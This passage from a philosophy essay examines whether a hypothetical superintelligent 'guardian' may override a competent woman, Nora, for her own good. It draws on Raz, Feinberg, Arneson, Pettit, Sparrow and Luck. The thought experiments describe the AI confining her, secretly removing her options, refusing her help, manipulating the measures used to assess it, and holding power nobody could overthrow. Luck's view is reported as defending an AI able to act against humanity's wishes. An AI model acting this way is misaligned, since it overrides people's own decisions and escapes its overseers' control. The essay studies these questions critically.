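*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AI systems a worldview in which they are stewards of human choice. Such a system would never override a competent person's informed refusal of help, even if the help would save her life. That rule protects Nora even from a guardian that is right about her welfare. The framework also stops an AI system from refusing to help because of a speculative distant harm, partly on the grounds that the system cannot claim to know such consequences. Nora's guardian does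 know them, so this second rule might not require it to give her piano lessons.

### Locking the door, closing the course and refusing to teach

The locked door is the easiest case for the sovereignty view to explain. The guardian confines Nora's body and decides what work she will do, and both are in her personal domain on any version of the view. On the encroachment view, the guardian also wrongs her by making a decision that was hers to make, and neither objection depends on how well the guardian judged.

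The insult view has more trouble with this case. The guardian may think Nora is one of the most sensible people in the city. It may believe, correctly, that it judges better than she does, or it may make no comparison at all, like the machine that rewords muddled questions. People also mind less when they are outclassed by something that outclasses everyone. Hardly anyone feels humiliated by losing at chess to a computer, though they might if they lost to a colleague.

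Cornell's version gives a different result, because he objects to acts that imply wholesale superiority, and the guardian's superiority is almost total. But he also thinks it matters whether an act singles anyone out, and the guardian would have locked in anyone about to make a comparable mistake. An insult theorist could say more simply that the guardian treats Nora's "no" as if it did not count. As with the doctor who admired Mrs Malette, though, that insult depends on Nora's authority to refuse.

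When the guardian closes the course, there is no refusal for it to ignore. Nora finds that nobody will train a pianist of her age, and she remains a doctor. The guardian has not touched her body or her property, and she never had authority over the conservatoire's budget. A sovereignty theorist has the same difficulty here as with Malcolm and the cigarettes.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a way of measuring what she has lost. They build on Amartya Sen's and Martha Nussbaum's work on capabilities. If *X* is the set of resources a person can obtain and *F* is the set of ways she can use them, her freedom is the set of lives she could lead by choosing something from each:

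*Q* = { *f*(*x*) : *x* is in *X* and *f* is in *F* }

With her own characteristics and the conditions of her society held constant, closing the course removes a resource from *X*, so *Q* shrinks. But *Q* would have shrunk by as much if the donor had gone bankrupt, and then nobody would have wronged her. Whether she was wronged depends on how she lost the options, which the size of *Q* doesn't show.

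The encroachment view can supply what is missing. The guardian moved its money to determine whether Nora would become a pianist, which was her decision to make. If it had moved the money because the teaching was poor, it would have been deciding how to use its own donations.

A sovereignty theorist might have a stronger objection to a guardian that does this all the time. Malcolm could empty a few shops for a week, but a guardian that foresaw every unwise plan could remove each option before anyone thought of it, and would never have to lock a door. Nora would have full authority over her life, but only approved choices would remain in it. Joseph Raz holds that autonomy requires a choice between genuinely diverse and valuable options (Kirby 2017, *The Service Conception*). If personal sovereignty includes a claim to some such range, the guardian's general practice violates it, though it is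 much less clear that removing a single option does.

The guardian's refusal to give Nora lessons is even harder to fault on the sovereignty view, because nobody is entitled to the guardian's teaching and Nora can still apply without it. A piano teacher, like Feinberg's surgeon, may decline a request.

Insult accounts were designed to condemn refusals like this one and that of Quong's lender, which seem objectionable because of the reason behind them. The guardian refuses because it believes Nora would use the lessons to make her life worse. That belief is true and Nora accepts it, so the justified-belief objection applies in full, and the guardian uses no force or trickery that an insult theorist could object to instead. The encroachment view condemns the refusal only if deciding not to help someone for her own good counts as taking over her decision, which is the view's most disputed application.

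The number of other teachers also matters. The guardian's refusal is an inconvenience if it is one of fifty teachers, but if it does all the teaching in the city, its refusal stops Nora almost as effectively as the locked door. We might then doubt that it is free to withhold lessons as it likes. An official who controls passports may not withhold one because he is sure the applicant would hate Australia. Rost describes a theory on which a state holds its powers as a fiduciary, someone obliged to act in another's interest under an arrangement that can be revoked. A guardian that runs the schools looks more like a fiduciary than like a friend with a piano. But a fiduciary that must serve Nora's *interests* could cite them as its reason for refusing, so she needs it to owe her a fair chance at what she chooses.

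### A guardian that counts autonomy

Defenders of the guardian can say that these examples leave out the welfare a person loses by being overruled. *Autonomy and Options* assumes that autonomy, leading one's life substantially on one's own terms, is a part of well-being. If so, a guardian that is right about Nora's welfare has already counted this loss and will seldom overrule her.

Suppose the guardian could improve her life by overruling her on ten occasions. Before we subtract for lost autonomy, these interventions would gain her 40, 25, 15, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units of welfare. She loses 4 units the first time she is overruled, and the loss grows by 4 each time because less and less of her life is her own doing. The guardian should then make only the three best interventions, for a net gain of 56 (80 − 24). A fourth would gain her 10 and lose her 16. Intervening all ten times would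 leave her 102 worse off (118 − 220), so a guardian that managed everything would be wrong about her welfare.

This makes the guardian much less alarming, but it intervenes where the gains are largest, which is likely to include her career and her marriage, the decisions that Feinberg most wanted to protect. Perhaps being overruled about something so important harms her more. If losing the decision about her career reduced her welfare by 45 instead of 4, the guardian would let her resign. Whether it locks the door then depends on how much her autonomy contributes to her welfare, which the guardian knows better than she does.

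A guardian that cares about Nora's autonomy only as part of her welfare would also have a reason to close the course secretly rather than lock her in. Part of the harm of locking her in is the misery it would cause her, and closing the course would spare her that.

If the guardian intervenes, Nora has no complaint on the welfare view, because the guardian has already counted her autonomy in assessing her welfare. *Autonomy and Options* contrasts this view with a common belief that autonomy matters apart from any contribution to our interests. A guardian that lets Nora go because independence is good for her has not acted on that belief. It resembles the doctor who left Bob without a feeding tube for his own good.

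### Raz on authority

Raz's theory of authority is a more direct challenge, because it implies that being right can give the guardian a claim to obedience. *What Is the Problem with Authority?* summarises his thought: if you let someone else decide for you, you may be more likely to do what you ought to do anyway. Kirby sets out three conditions that an authority has to meet on Raz's account:

1. The *normal justification* condition: a person conforms better to the reasons that already apply to her if she lets the authority's commands guide her than if she does not.
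2. The *independence* condition: on the matter in question, it is better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself.
3. The *dependence* condition: the authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh those reasons.

A command that meets these conditions gives Nora a duty. She has a reason to obey it and an exclusionary reason not to act on her reasons for doing otherwise. The guardian's command would exclude Nora's reasons in the way that Mrs Malette's refusal was supposed to exclude the doctor's.

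Obeying the guardian is quite acceptable in some matters. If it tells Nora to take five milligrams of a blood pressure drug instead of ten, she will do better by obeying, and there is nothing especially valuable about picking one's own dose. Her career is different because, in Raz's view, autonomous people partly create their own moral world. By taking up projects, commitments and relationships, they help define what is valuable for them. The guardian could choose a better profession for Nora than she would, but it could not make the commitment for her.

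*Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* describes a woman who has had many relationships and jobs, none of which suited her. She knows of studies showing that people are significantly more satisfied with marriages and jobs that experts choose for them. She has good reason to think others would choose better than she would, yet many people in her position would hesitate to let them. The independence condition can explain why that hesitation might be reasonable. Accepting might also be reasonable, but then the experts would have her consent, whereas Nora's guardian does not have Nora's.

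The exception still depends on how accurate the guardian is. According to Kirby, Raz derives all reasons for action from what is valuable, and he values autonomy as an aspect of the good life. The value of deciding for oneself must therefore be weighed against the value of deciding well. If choosing her own career is worth 20 to Nora and choosing badly would make her worse off by 10, the guardian has no authority over the matter, but if choosing badly would make her worse off by 30, it apparently does. As guardians become more accurate, people lose more by not following them, so there are fewer decisions they may make for themselves.

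Even so, it does not justify any of the three things the guardian might do. Raz's theory is about commands and the duty to obey them, and closing a course or refusing to give lessons is not a command. A right to command also does not obviously include a right to lock doors. Someone who has promised to visit a friend has a duty to go, but the friend may not drag her there. A guardian that satisfied Raz's conditions could at most tell Nora to stay in medicine, and she would then be wrong to resign.

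Another question is whether Nora has to know that the guardian meets the conditions. Raz modified parts of his account in *The Problem of Authority*, and Kirby quotes a passage from that article where Raz requires that an authority's legitimacy be knowable to its subjects. On this reading, Nora still relies on her own judgment when she obeys, because she has judged the guardian worth obeying. But Kirby argues that Raz says the opposite elsewhere, when he allows a government with true principles to have authority over citizens who will never accept them, and thinks Raz has to choose between the two positions.

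Rost doubts that people could assess a superintelligence's record. Its actions would change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened otherwise. For example, if it locks Nora in, she never sees the life it saved her from. It could also anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it. A partial remedy would be for the guardian to write down forecasts for a thousand people, without intervening in their lives, and let anyone check the forecasts ten years later. Accurate forecasts would be good evidence as long as the guardian had not secretly made them come true.

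Even an excellent record that everyone can check may not give the guardian a right to give orders. Rost cites David Estlund's term for the mistake of thinking it does, the "expert/boss fallacy". A man might have much better teeth if he obeyed the dentist next door, who shouts "floss!" over the fence every evening. He has good reason to floss, but it is hard to believe that he has a duty to obey her, or that he owes her an apology when he doesn't.

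### Good choosers, bad choosers and unequal gains

Arneson would have us consider people who need a guardian more than Nora does. His complaint that antipaternalism favours good choosers is stronger when the alternative is a guardian that never errs. Suppose Nora's life would be worth 85 if the guardian left her alone and 90 if it stepped in whenever this would help her. Paul, who grew up in a chaotic household and has always been impulsive, would have a life worth 40 without the guardian and 80 with it. A rule against interfering would leave Nora 5 worse off and Paul 40 worse off. Arneson adds that many people think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient would otherwise be. If we therefore count Paul's gains double, his loss under the rule rises to 80.

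Arneson is writing about laws, which have to treat Nora and Paul alike, but the guardian could manage only Paul. This would avoid restricting people who choose well, but it would make the insult worse. Everyone would know what being managed meant, and Paul would have less say over his life than his neighbours because of an upbringing he did not choose.

A defender of sovereignty can agree that Paul's bad luck gives him a claim to something, perhaps more of the guardian's advice than Nora gets, more money, and the option of putting the guardian in charge of his savings. If he takes that option, he has consented and nobody is acting paternalistically. But a bad chooser may refuse the arrangement he most needs, and some of the 40 is then lost for good. That seems a serious reason for the guardian to intervene, perhaps a sufficient one when Paul is about to ruin his health. Such a reason can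 outweigh Paul's authority over his own life, but it would be odd to tell him that his bad luck meant he never had that authority.

### Whether sovereignty binds a being that is not an equal

Feinberg modelled personal sovereignty on the sovereignty of nations, which are equals in law. The guardian is not Nora's equal, so perhaps it no more needs her permission than a parent needs a toddler's.

Nations count as equals even though they differ in power and skill. Tuvalu has about ten thousand people and far fewer economists than the United States, but that doesn't give the United States a right to run Tuvalu's budget. Colonial powers used to claim that their greater competence entitled them to govern other peoples. Their claims to competence were mostly false and self-serving, so rejecting them doesn't settle whether a ruler who really is more competent would be entitled to govern. But many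 people who reject colonial rule would not change their minds if they learned that some colony had been well run.

Children are the better comparison. Parents may overrule a four-year-old because the child cannot yet understand and weigh what is at stake. Being cleverer is not enough alone, or a brilliant mother could go on overruling her thirty-year-old daughter. Nora can understand and weigh what is at stake, and the guardian's arrival did not make her less able to. If her authority depends on reaching a certain level of competence, it does not matter how far above that level someone else is.

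Arneson's criticism of Kant raises some difficulty for this answer. Kantians base human dignity on rational agency, the capacity to set ends and act on reasons, and hold that nothing could be more valuable than this capacity. Arneson replies that it is a bundle of abilities that come in degrees, and that its value is great but finite. If authority varied with these abilities, the guardian would have far more of it than Nora. But Nora would then also have more authority over her life than Paul has over his, and few people would accept this. Anyone who thinks that Nora and Paul have equal authority already believes that differences in these abilities above some level do not affect authority.

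It is harder to say what sets the level. A society of much abler people might regard Nora as we regard a twelve-year-old and keep her from making decisions they found easy. If the guardian's world became so complicated that nobody could explain to her what a choice involved, she might really lose the ability to make it. But she does not need to follow the guardian's calculations to understand that her present choice will leave her poor and missing her patients, just as a patient does not need to know how a scanner works to understand a diagnosis.

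Rost argues that theories of government assume rough cognitive parity between rulers and ruled. John Rawls requires citizens to be able to follow the justifications their rulers give them, and Philip Pettit requires them to be able to contest what their rulers do. Rost thinks that without parity we need new theories of legitimacy and domination, not just better institutions. Nora's right to decide about her own career does not seem to depend on parity in the same way. She can have that right without being able to supervise anyone, though she would need something like parity to enforce it.

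### Power that the guardian never uses

The objections so far depend on the guardian doing something or refusing to do something, but republican philosophers think its power is objectionable even if it never does anything to Nora. On Pettit's definition, which Sparrow uses, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the other person's interests as she judges them. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the standard example of a slave who is unfree even though her kind master never interferes with her, because he could at any moment.

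Sparrow applies this to a superintelligence that is friendly to human beings. People might survive and prosper under it, but only for as long as it allowed them to, like the pets of a kind owner. He thinks it would not be enough for a friendly system to consult people before acting, because power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can check it when they are not persuaded and, in the last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He accepts that people might remain free if the system were designed so that it could never want to act against their interests, but he doubts that anyone could build such a system.

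A Kantian can reach a similar conclusion from independence, the principle with which Ripstein wanted to replace the harm principle. If each person is entitled not to be subject to another's choice, the fact that a choice is good does not justify imposing it on someone.

Both objections apply however accurate the guardian is, because they do not depend on what it decides. But they make it hard to say who has wronged Nora. A guardian that could lock her door but never does has not trespassed, taken over any decision or expressed any opinion of her. Sparrow claims that she is unfree, but she could be unfree without the guardian having mistreated her. If anyone has mistreated her, it is probably the people who built the guardian, and Sparrow concludes that they should stop their work.

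*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) argues that being dominated might not be so bad. Sparrow's argument applies equally to God, who could also interfere whenever he chose and whom nobody could overthrow, so anyone who hopes that God exists must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. He thinks it would be clearly better if a friendly AI could act against humanity's interests and stopped the attack than if it could not and the attack succeeded. He concludes that we should want only as much freedom as still allows the right kind of agent to dominate us for the right reasons.

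That seems correct about the aliens, but the AI stops the attack for their sake. The example shows that it can be good for something to have the power to prevent people from harming others, which most critics of paternalism would grant. It does not show that the same power is acceptable when the guardian would use it on Nora for her own good. Luck's one paternalistic example comes from Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, though as little as possible, because children could not otherwise get the care and intimacy they need. But Luck accepts that children's vulnerability may justify this when nothing similar would justify it for adults.

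The republican objection does explain why it is more troubling for the guardian to refuse Nora lessons than for a piano teacher to do so. The teacher can refuse to teach her but can't decide whether she learns. If the guardian does all the teaching, it can decide that whenever it likes. Nora then has to hope that it approves of her plans, and she has to ask its permission even if it would say yes.

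Giving people control over the guardian would reduce its domination but might not protect Nora. According to Rost, Pettit thinks that state coercion avoids domination when citizens share equally in controlling those in power. Suppose the city's residents could switch the guardian off by majority vote but keep it on because they like the results. It then locks Nora's door under a policy that she was free to vote against. Pettit might reply that the policy fails to track her interests as she judges them. But if an equal share in controlling the guardian is enough, she is not dominated even though she cannot leave her house.
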